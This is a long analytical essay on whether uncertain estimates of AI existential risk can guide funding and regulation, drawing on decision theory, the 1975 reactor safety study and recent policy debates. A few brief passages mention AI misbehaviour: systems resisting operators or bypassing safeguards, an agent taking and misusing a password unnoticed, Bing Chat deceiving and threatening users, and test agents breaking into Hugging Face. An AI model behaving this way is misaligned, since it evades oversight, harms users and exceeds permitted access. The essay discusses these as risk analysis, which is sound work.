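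Karnofsky applied his discount even to a claimed "1% chance of saving the world". He thought rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, and that few of these had succeeded. Kaas doubts that a few failures are much evidence against such estimates. If ten independent projects each had a 10% chance of success, there would be a 35% chance that all ten failed. If a hundred such projects all failed, that would be strong evidence that the estimates were too high, since the chance of it happening would be less than 1 in 30,000 if they were right. Neither Karnofsky nor Kaas gives a count of actual successes and failures.

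In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would imply drastic measures, such as much greater spending or a halt to AI development. For that reason, they too want the 1% justified first. If a critic doubts that the risk is anywhere near 1%, a defender who replies that 1% isn't tiny has assumed the number in dispute.

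The critic makes the same mistake if he dismisses the whole subject as Pascal's mugging, because he is assuming that the probability is tiny. A fairer test is whether the estimate depends on the size of the stake. The mugger gives no reason to believe in his magic powers, and nobody would consider his threat without the enormous number of victims. Hubinger worried because his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That reason would be just as good or bad if failure could harm only a thousand people. The case for taking AI risk seriously is therefore not a mugging, but that alone doesn't show that the probability is 1%.

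Defenders of an untested estimate may not need to show that it is accurate. Suppose that a $10 billion programme would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth, and that a government will pay up to $10 million to save a life. If the risk is 1%, the programme saves eight million lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, each life costs $125,000, still well below the government's limit. The programme stops being worthwhile only when the risk falls below about 1 in 800,000, so its supporters can accept a very large discount on the 1% estimate.

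The "tenth" in this example is also an untested estimate. If the programme would cut the risk by only one part in 10,000, the government should pay for it only if the risk is above about 1 in 800. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk from AI by 2100 at only about three times that level. Hurford's doubts in 2013 were mainly about whether people could reliably influence the far future. Someone who fully accepts the 1% still has to address those doubts before deciding what to fund.

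## Can priorities be set without such numbers?

People who refuse to use a poor estimate still have to spend their money on something. Suppose a government has $10 billion for preventing disasters and spends $6 billion on floods, $4 billion on pandemics and nothing on AI. Defenders of numerical estimates argue that this government has treated the risk from AI as negligible, even if no official wrote down a probability. They would rather have the probability in writing so that others can dispute it.

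The Metaculus product manager who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor made a related point about asteroids. Scientists can defend their estimate of the asteroid risk far better than anyone can defend a p(doom), but the risk is very small and the estimate is unlikely to change much. A government dividing its money among asteroids, the climate and AI may learn less from a well-supported argument about an unlikely danger than from several speculative arguments about a larger one. If it funded work only on risks with well-supported estimates, it would favour the risks that are easiest to measure.

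### What a budget reveals

A budget of zero doesn't always mean that the funder thinks a risk is negligible. A foundation might put the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year and still give nothing to prevent it, because it knows of no project that would help. Its budget would be the same as that of a foundation that gives nothing because it thinks nuclear war is impossible.

Even when a choice depends on likelihood, it usually implies only a bound on the probability. Say a town refuses to spend $1 million on a wall that would prevent a $50 million flood. If it cares only about expected cost, it must think the chance of a flood during the wall's life is below 2%, but it could think the chance is 1.9% or one in a billion. If the town then buys movable barriers that do the same job for $200,000, it must also think the chance is above 0.4%. Both decisions make sense for any probability between 0.4%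 and 2%, so the council can make them without choosing a number in that range.

Some choices need only a ranking of the probabilities. Suppose the town can afford to protect only one of two similar neighbourhoods on the same river, one lower than the other. The lower one floods whenever the higher one does, and sometimes when it doesn't, so the council can choose it without knowing how often the river rises. But if the homes in the higher neighbourhood are worth ten times as much, the council has to judge whether the lower one floods more than ten times as often. Comparing AI with pandemics is more like the second case, since the two differ in the possible losses and in how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

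The defenders are therefore right that priorities involve judgements of likelihood, but they often exaggerate how precise those judgements have to be.

### How high would the risk have to be?

A funder can use this by working out the lowest probability at which a programme would be worth its cost. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A programme costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, which is roughly a year of the world's economic output. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the programme saves

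*p* × 0.01 × $100 trillion = *p* × $1 trillion

in expectation. It pays for itself if *p* is above 0.1%.

The table compares three probabilities. Two of them, 0.38% and 3%, are the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction, used here only as examples of expert disagreement. The last column assumes the programme removes a tenth as much of the risk.

| Probability of the loss | Saving if the programme removes 1% of the risk | Saving if it removes 0.1% of the risk |
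|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $0.01 billion |
| 0.38% | $3.8 billion | $0.38 billion |
| 3% | $30 billion | $3 billion |

In the middle column, people who put the probability at 0.38% and 3% both support the programme, so they can fund it without settling their disagreement. They would still need to settle it with someone who puts the probability at 0.01%, because on that estimate they would be paying $1 billion to save $100 million.

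In the last column, the programme is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1%, so it no longer is for the person at 0.38%. The risk multiplied by the share of it that the programme removes has to exceed one in 100,000. The estimate of a 1% reduction therefore needs as much support as the estimate of the risk. It may be harder to support, because nobody can watch the same technology develop both with and without the programme. The programme could even do harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI might. If it were as likely to add 1% to the risk as to remove 1%, its expected saving would be zero however large the risk was.

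A fixed budget also makes breaking even too low a standard. If the funder could save $5 for every dollar spent elsewhere, this programme would have to save $5 billion, which in the middle column requires a risk above 0.5%. The people who put the risk at 0.38% and those who put it at 3% would then disagree about whether to fund it.

### Paying to find out

A weak estimate can justify an inquiry when it can't justify a programme. Suppose again that the same $1 billion programme removes 1% of the risk. A funder thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk is 1%, in which case the programme would save $10 billion, and a 95% chance that there is no risk. She shouldn't fund the programme now, because it would cost $1 billion and save an expected $0.5 billion.

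Someone then offers her a study for $20 million. If the study were certain to give the right answer, it would have a 5% chance of leading her to fund the programme and gain $9 billion after costs. Otherwise she would keep her money, so the study would be worth $450 million in expectation.

A real study of a speculative technology would be less reliable. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the risk is real, and she funds the programme only if the study reports a risk. Her decision tree has these branches:

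| What the study reports | What is true | Chance | What she does | Gain or loss, before paying for the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A risk | The risk is real | 4% | Funds the programme | +$9 billion |
| A risk | There is no risk | 19% | Funds the programme | −$1 billion |
| No risk | Either | 77% | Keeps her money | 0 |

The value of the study is

0.04 × $9 billion − 0.19 × $1 billion = $170 million,

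which is still more than eight times its price. This is so even though most of its alarms are false. When the study reports a risk, there is only about a one in six chance that the risk is real.

The 5% is also a guess, but the funder can work out how far it could fall before the study would no longer be worth buying. Without a study, she should fund the programme only if she puts the chance that the risk is real above 10%. The 80% reliable study is worth buying if that chance is above about 3%, and a perfect study would be worth buying at just over 0.2%. Someone who can defend "at least 3%" but not "at least 10%" can therefore justify buying the study but not yet funding the programme.

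More research isn't always a good answer, though. If the study were right only 60% of the time, she would lose money on average by following its alarms. She would do better to ignore it, so it would be worth nothing to her. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament that have come due would have made a poor study of this kind, because the participants who worried about extinction had made mostly the same near-term predictions as those who didn't. Even an accurate study has no value if it takes ten years and the danger arrives in five.

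### What large funders do

Some of the largest funders in this field have used probabilities without letting a calculation decide each grant. Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived fund for work on the long-term future, said that it made rough calculations for only a minority of its grants. But when considering many applications, he also had in mind standard figures for the probabilities of various catastrophes and for how far funding could reduce them. Skipping the calculation therefore doesn't make a grant less dependent on guesses, and it makes those guesses harder for an applicant to challenge. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers, similarly looks for proxies for expected value instead of calculating it directly.

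Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, developed worldview diversification, an approach that divides its money among several outlooks it finds plausible. People alive now might matter most under one outlook, animals under another and the far future under a third. A funder who maximised expected value could give everything to the third because its stakes are enormous. Open Philanthropy justified diversification partly by arguing that it also maximises expected value under certain assumptions. This can happen, for example, if each cause has only a few excellent projects, so that extra money does less good the more a cause already has.

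The organisation still supports causes as different as farm animal welfare and AI safety, and assesses each by how important, neglected and tractable it is. These criteria leave room for judgement, but the importance of a danger depends partly on its probability. Nobody can infer that probability from the size of an AI safety budget, because neglectedness and tractability also affect the budget.

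Open Philanthropy also described its work as "hits-based giving", meaning that it would accept many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. If a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million each, and three achieve $50 million worth of good each while the rest achieve nothing, the grants cost $100 million and achieve $150 million worth of good. If only one succeeded, they would achieve half of what they cost. The funder therefore needs to know roughly how many grants will succeed, though not which ones.

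A funder of medical research can eventually count the successes and adjust. That is much harder with existential risk, because a grant that prevented an extinction may look exactly like one that achieved nothing.

### A number for reactor accidents

The best-documented precedent concerns nuclear power. In 1957 an official U.S. study estimated an upper limit for the damage from a large reactor accident, but experts did not then think it possible to estimate the probability of one. In August 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it had begun a study of the risk, to help decide the future of a law that limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of reactors in 1975 and later that year published the result, the *Reactor Safety Study*, often known as the Rasmussen report after its director, the engineer Norman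 Rasmussen.

The study put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. No commercial reactor had had one, but by 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for a total of only about 300 years. A clean record of that length could rule out little except rates above about 1% a year, 200 times the study's figure, so any assurance that the risk was lower than that came from calculation.

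The engineers used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows everything that could happen next. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to everything that could cause it. The engineers then estimated the probability of each step and combined them. As an invented example, suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Either of two pumps can cool the reactor on its own, and each fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so a burst pipe leads to a loss of cooling once in ten million years.

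Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a single fault disables both pumps, which engineers call a common cause failure. The accident becomes 11 times as likely. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency equipment, and the operators had to improvise to keep the fuel cool.

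The commission announced the study's results with great confidence, claiming in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a person living near one had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission with misgivings about the study, especially its Executive Summary. In July 1977 the commission set up a panel of seven, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included both critics and defenders of the study.

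In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the panel wrote that it could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated the margin of error. The study treated common causes inadequately, which may have made the risk look too small. It also ignored operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry, which made the risk look too large. Much of the data was sparse, and some of the statistical methods were wrong.

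Outsiders had also struggled to follow the calculations, so they could not review them properly. XiXiDu would make a similar complaint about the Singularity Institute in 2010, but Rasmussen's team had published its working at great length. Publishing the reasoning behind a number doesn't help much if experts can't follow it.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless thought the method sound and wanted the commission to use it more widely. They did not object to subjective probabilities in general. They pointed out that betting odds at a racecourse match the results remarkably well over time, and they would let experienced engineers use their judgement to fill gaps in the data. One panel member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

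### The regulator's response

On 18 January 1979 the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a new policy statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The commission also accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute figures uncritically in regulation or public policy.

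The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not reject the whole study. In the same statement, it told its staff to keep using the parts with adequate data and supported wider use of the method. This continued support was easy to miss. A few days later, *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's Nuclear Reactors* told television viewers that the government had found some of its own reassurances about nuclear safety unfounded. Replying to a letter dated 23 January, the commission explained that it had accepted the panel's report but had not withdrawn its support for the study.

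The new instructions set a different standard for each use of the method. The staff could use it to compare the importance of different accident sequences if the cases were similar enough. To estimate the absolute probability that part of a reactor would fail, they needed adequate data and had to either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. They could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.

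A staff survey from December 1978 gives some idea of how much damage the figures had done. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the commission's staff, sent it to the appeal board in a dispute over a planned reactor in Kansas. The staff found many documents that mentioned the study, but only a few licensing decisions in which it played a substantial part and only three items that needed reconsideration. In one of these, the staff had used the core-melt figure as a benchmark for a proposed safety target. They also admitted that most of the commission's letters about the study had not properly described its uncertainty, so officials might have used the figures to dismiss legitimate concerns. A number can therefore affect decisions even when the formal reasons for them don't mention it.

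### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant stopped. A relief valve opened and failed to close, so cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation was released.

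The accident began with a transient (a disturbance to normal operation), followed by a small loss of coolant, and human error made it worse. Rasmussen's team had identified all three as important contributors to the risk. That ranking was useful, but the commission had made too little use of it in its research and regulation, as Harold Lewis's panel had complained six months before the accident.

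This success is easy to exaggerate. The study had analysed two plants of other designs, and transients, small leaks and human errors are broad categories that cover many possible accidents, so it had not predicted this one. A better example may be a problem with a check valve, a valve that lets water flow in only one direction. Rasmussen's team found that this problem contributed the most to the core-melt probability in one type of reactor, and by 1978 it had been dealt with in the reactors that had it. The repair was sensible whether the chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 or one in 1,000.

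The accident also cast doubt on the total estimated chance of a core melt, one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By then the large commercial reactors had run for perhaps 400 years combined. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time would have been only about 2%. At one in 1,000 a year, it would have been about 33%. The accident was therefore about 17 times as likely at the higher rate, though one accident can't settle what the true rate was.

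A ranking of accident sequences can be right even when the total risk is wrong, as long as the estimates are all off by a similar factor. If every sequence is ten times as likely as the engineers thought, the order stays the same. But if they have underestimated fires a hundredfold and everything else only slightly, the order may be wrong too. The panel suspected uneven errors of this kind, and it was not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. The ranking was therefore more useful for comparing the sequences that the engineers had studied carefully than for deciding what they could ignore.

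The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later made the method a regular part of its work. In June 1989 it formed a committee of American and foreign experts to review its update of the study. According to the commission's *Description of Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the method now plays a major role in regulation, but alongside engineering judgement.

### How far does the comparison go?

The nuclear engineers had advantages that forecasters of a speculative technology lack. Reactors existed, so the engineers could diagram each system from its drawings. Many of the pumps and valves had failure records, or resembled equipment that did. Nobody has a design for a superintelligent AI from which to draw a fault tree, or failure rates for the steps that matter most, such as whether the system would resist its operators. An AI system might also look for ways to get past its safety measures, which a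 broken valve can't do.

Regulators and the industry could also correct their estimates from experience with reactors. Three Mile Island was a costly accident, but they were able to learn from it. Nobody could correct an estimate of extinction risk in that way, because no one would be left to learn from the event.

Engineers can still use the method on AI systems that already exist. They could trace how an AI agent might obtain a password, use it without permission and go unnoticed, and then work out which safeguard would interrupt the most such sequences. As with the check valve, they could justify a repair this way without a reliable estimate of the total risk. But the analysis would not show how a future system might bypass all the safeguards at once.

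The commission's unreliable number was reassuring. If the commission had divided its safety budget using a total that was 20 times too low, it could have spent too little on reactors, just as a funder with an inflated p(doom) might spend too much on AI.

### Plans for many futures

Some planners try to avoid estimating likelihood at all. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two approaches. Under "predict-then-act", officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those ranked highest. Under "monitor-and-adapt", they look for measures that would help in many possible futures, then adjust their plans as evidence arrives.

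Britain has used the first approach. Pandemic influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials expected a pandemic, but they did not prepare for a disease that spread through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. The national security assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. It may leave out a danger that nobody can estimate well, which is what defenders of numerical estimates fear.

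Robust decision making is a formal version of the second approach. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, find where it fails, and look for changes that would make it fail less badly. The example below uses invented figures for total cost in billions of dollars, which includes the plan itself and any damage. The last column gives the largest gap between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan for the same future.

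| Plan | No crisis | Slow crisis | Fast crisis | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 50 | 200 | 160 |
| Train a general emergency team | 2 | 15 | 70 | 30 |
| Build a specialised shutdown system | 20 | 60 | 40 | 45 |

The emergency team is the best plan only in a slow crisis, but it is never more than $30 billion worse than the best plan. A government that wants to avoid a very bad mistake could choose the emergency team without assigning a probability to any of the three futures.

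But likelihood still matters. If slow and fast crises are equally likely, the team has a lower expected cost than waiting only if the chance of a crisis is above about 2.4%. Someone confident that the chance is one in a million would reasonably object to spending the $2 billion. By starting with the plans, the government learns which probability it needs to argue about, and it only has to settle whether that probability is above about 2.4%.

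Mengesha and colleagues apply these principles to government responses to four kinds of AI threat, namely AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control, and the concentration of power. For each threat, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intentional, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then ask which government capabilities would help in each scenario. In a small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. If that result holds, a government could begin with those two before anyone agrees on the probability of a crisis.

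The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each, so Mengesha and colleagues don't rely much on the ranking. They give the scenarios no weights, but ranking capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help treats every scenario as equally important. Splitting one cyberattack scenario into two would move defences against cyberattacks up the ranking, even though nothing in the world had changed. Dividing probability equally among whatever outcomes one happens to list has the same problem.

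Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this by choosing the features in advance. They mention an American list of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The list of capabilities that planners drew from it also favored terrorism. But when several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, Mengesha and colleagues chose the most severe one. This is reasonable for emergency planning, but their results therefore can't show how much of a whole budget should go to severe crises.

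### Forecasts that lead to a decision

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of AGI mainly to build scenarios. They compare this with military planning, in which governments prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the conflict is plausible and its consequences would be serious. Planners would also prepare for several possible AI futures, including some in which AGI arrives very soon.

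Calling a scenario "plausible" is still a judgement of likelihood, and it needs a lower limit because planners can't prepare for every imaginable disaster. But deciding that AGI within five years is plausible takes much less evidence than deciding whether its probability is 10% or 40%, and plausibility may be enough to justify a cheap contingency plan.

Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. Possible triggers include an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. A government that now expects AGI to be decades away could agree to revise its plans if either happened. This is a useful compromise for people who disagree about the future, because they can accept the same trigger while expecting different results.

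A trigger is useful only if someone can tell when it has been met. The best evidence on how much AI research has been automated is in the companies' internal records, and Sarma and colleagues note that the public evidence comes largely from laboratory staff with reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. An institution that waited for a clear signal might also have no time to build what it needed if AGI arrived within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect. Some preparations therefore have to begin before the trigger is met, and whether they are justified depends again on the break-even question.

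They also propose making forecasts conditional on what people do, so that a minister gets one forecast with a programme and one without it. But in the break-even illustration, a programme that removes 1% of a 3% risk lowers it only to 2.97%. No forecaster has a record that could show whether her judgement is accurate to 0.03 percentage points, so the minister would also need evidence of how the programme works.

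## Who must prove what when governments consider restrictions?

A minister who wants to train an emergency team has to justify the cost. If she wants to forbid companies from building certain AI models, she also has to justify overruling people who disagree. In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden of evidence "asymmetric". Advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates of the risk, so they must defend those estimates, including against the charge of exaggeration, while opponents don't have to defend low ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used them to demand restrictions.

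Narayanan and Kapoor base this rule on legitimacy, arguing that a state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a government that permits a dangerous technology also imposes a risk on people who disagree. A woman who lives beside a chemical plant never agreed to the risk of an explosion, and she may reasonably reject the owner's belief that the plant is safe. Few people think the owner's freedom settles the matter. If advanced AI could kill everyone, then everyone is in her position, and the principle alone doesn't show whose doubts should prevail. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that chemical plants have exploded, whereas the danger from superintelligent AI is itself in dispute.

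Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that uncertainty also applies to this claim, and asked how they could be confident about a law's effect on that risk if nobody can estimate it.

People can sometimes know that something raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A driver who has no idea how often cars crash still knows that worn brakes make a crash more likely. She knows this because engineers understand brakes and have seen many fail, so Narayanan and Kapoor need similarly good reasons for their claims about what raises or lowers a risk.

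*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives reasons against "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open models. If most applications depended on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model could expose many users, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that safety research needs. A country that relied on restricting access to AI would also be badly prepared if somebody stole a model.

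These are good reasons to expect some risks to rise, but they mostly concern misuse and accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence. They also argue that central control would encourage developers to give AI systems more autonomy and more access to data, which could create the danger the controls were meant to prevent. Like the arguments for restriction, this is a conjecture about a technology nobody has built. To conclude that restrictions would raise total risk, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to weigh these effects against each other, which requires probabilities they say nobody has.

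Opponents of a law don't need to predict anything to argue that its supporters haven't justified it. But if they claim that the law would make extinction more likely, they are making a forecast and should support it with evidence.

### Policies for either future

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call the aim resilience, meaning a society's capacity to suffer a shock, limit the harm and keep working. Their examples include research on AI risks, early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) adds better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, which could stop a terrorist whether or not he had used AI.

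Narayanan and Kapoor argue for research partly because some uncertainty is temporary. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly help to show whether a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals is possible at all. However, the astronomers had seven years and knew which measurements they needed. Nobody knows how long the research on AI would take, or whether it would finish before someone built such an AI.

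The same reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Suppose that resilience would prevent one catastrophe in 20 and a ban would prevent one in two. Resilience helps whether the risk is high or low, but a person who thought catastrophe nearly certain would regret choosing it over a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor call most of their measures "no regret" policies, but that is true only for people who think the risk is fairly low or that restrictions wouldn't work.

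Some of their proposals would help only in some futures. They want governments to promote competition and open models "cautiously" and to be ready to change course, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. But nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, as they point out when discussing bans on such models. A government that promotes open models is therefore betting that uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely. Their own test favours policies that do no harm if the underlying assumptions are wrong, so open models need a better defence than early-warning systems do.

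People with very different expectations of AI can still agree on much of the programme. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison with earlier technologies but says the policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is abnormally dangerous, it is even more important for defences to keep up with attackers.

Agreement on resilience has not yet led to much action. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that the U.S. government's record on resilience was underwhelming, and they blamed a slow political system in which too many people can block a decision. A legislator who votes against a restriction therefore can't assume that the government will build resilience instead.

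### Evidence that companies don't have to publish

When evidence is scarce, the side that has to supply it will usually lose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that some evidence about AI is missing for reasons unrelated to how safe AI is.

One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Companies also have a legal reason to keep problems quiet, or to avoid recording them at all. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help someone sue the company.

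Another reason is that researchers study what they can measure. They can easily test whether a language model makes openly hostile remarks about a group of people. It is harder to detect subtler prejudice in the words a model associates with the group, and harder still to predict how millions of conversations will affect a society.

A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. If each mission had a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be

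0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%. Nine successes were therefore weak evidence of safety, although Casper and colleagues report that they contributed to engineers' neglect of the warnings.

Bias in the evidence can make AI look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. A company may advertise a danger because it makes the product sound powerful, and researchers paid to look for dangers may publish only the alarming results. The bias is therefore a better reason to collect more evidence than to assume that the hidden facts are frightening.

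Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the U.S. Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. They cite these statements alongside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised a Californian AI bill for emphasising hypothetical risks.

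The resemblance is real, but people remember the tobacco and fossil fuel cases because the warnings were right. Measuring how often a demand for proof does harm would also require counting false alarms, which Casper and colleagues do not do. By 1965, researchers had also compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. The ozone layer is a closer precedent for advanced AI. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction prompted people to look for it.

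Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers do it, as when a food company must print nutrition facts on the packet. Ignorance about AI can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, such as having developers register their largest models with the government or let independent experts assess the risks.

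They describe these goals as "fully risk-agnostic", which isn't quite right. Nobody proposes a government register of harmless software such as spreadsheets, so choosing to register AI models already assumes that they might be dangerous, though it assumes far less than a ban does.

Some process rules are now law. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Such laws can still miss important events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may be poorly suited to such an incident and that the European reporting duty also has serious limits. A government that counts the reports it receives may conclude that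 accidents are rare when the law just doesn't cover them.

### How far apart are the two sides?

Casper and colleagues criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan. Bommasani and his co-authors write that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They propose listing the risks, studying how much AI adds to each one, listing the possible policies, and planning which policy would suit which conditions.

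Casper and colleagues find these steps easy to agree with but too vague, since nobody could tell when they were complete. They also point out that the article did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect. Such ties are a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

On the main question the two sides almost agree. Bommasani and his co-authors reserve the high standard for highly committal policy, and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules. Bommasani's article also favours a registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues say it gives regulators no particular role in either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend "evidence-seeking policies", including transparency requirements for developers. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to make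 disclosure compulsory now, and how much to suspect the motives of people who would rather wait.

They could disagree more sharply about rules that are hard to classify. Suppose a law forbids a company to release a model until an independent expert has approved its safety report. The law demands a document, as a process rule does, but it becomes a ban if no expert is willing to approve any report. Casper and colleagues answer a related worry, that reporting rules will lead to restrictions, by saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer for a duty to publish a report, but not for a duty to get one approved, because the expert's refusal would itself block the release.

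### The costs of the two errors

How much evidence a law needs depends on what each possible mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which is what society loses by restricting something harmless. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, which is how much worse off society is if it ignores a real danger than if it had passed the law. Passing the law has the better expected result when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when

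*p*/(1 − *p*) > *F*/*M*.

The man with the short ladder used the same rule to decide whether to climb. The rule also gives roughly the standards courts apply. *p* must be above 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and above 10/11 (about 91%) if punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one.

To use invented figures, suppose a government is considering two laws against a danger that, if real, will cause a $10 trillion disaster unless somebody prevents it. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would cost them $20 million and give the government a 1% chance of preventing the disaster. Banning the most powerful models would cost $300 billion in lost benefits and have only a 50% chance of preventing it, because some developers would evade the ban.

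| | Reporting duty | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the law (*F*) | $0.02 billion | $300 billion |
| Expected saving if the danger is real | $100 billion | $5,000 billion |
| Saving minus cost (*M*) | $99.98 billion | $4,700 billion |
| *F*/*M* | 0.0002 | 0.064 |
| Worthwhile if *p* is above | 0.02% | 6% |

Justifying the ban requires a probability of disaster 300 times as high as justifying the reporting duty. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, and both figures lie between the two thresholds. If these were estimates of this disaster, the two groups could agree to require reports and reject the ban without settling which estimate was right.

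How likely the disaster must be to justify the ban depends heavily on the other inputs. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2026 essay that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because open models soon catch up with the best closed ones. Governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and AI has no equivalent. If the ban had only a 5% chance of preventing the disaster, the disaster would have to be more than 60% likely for the ban to be worthwhile. If the disaster were 100 times as bad, as it might be for someone who counts the loss of future generations, the original ban would be worthwhile once the probability of disaster passed 0.06%.

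Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that it is uncertain whether each policy would help or hurt, and that nobody knows how to put a dollar value on an illegitimate restriction of freedom. We can still see how different values would change the required probability. For someone who considers the restriction as bad as losing another $300 billion, the probability must be above 12% rather than 6% to justify it. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify the restriction cannot use the formula, but better evidence about the risk would not change her mind either.

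The table also compares a ban now with no ban ever. If the government could instead pass the ban next year, after reading a year of incident reports, the main risk of waiting would be the harm done in the meantime. That favors starting with reports unless, within that year, the disaster could happen or developers could release something that nobody can withdraw.

### Putting the burden on developers

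A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show that it is safe and effective, whereas the maker of a new chair can generally sell it until somebody shows that it is dangerous. Under the precautionary principle, governments would treat a risky technology more like the medicine. The weak version only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cheap safeguards, a standard that the reporting duty in the table would easily meet. Under the strong version, developers must not proceed until they have shown that their technology will not cause serious harm. This moves the burden of proof to the developers, who must stop if neither side can prove anything.

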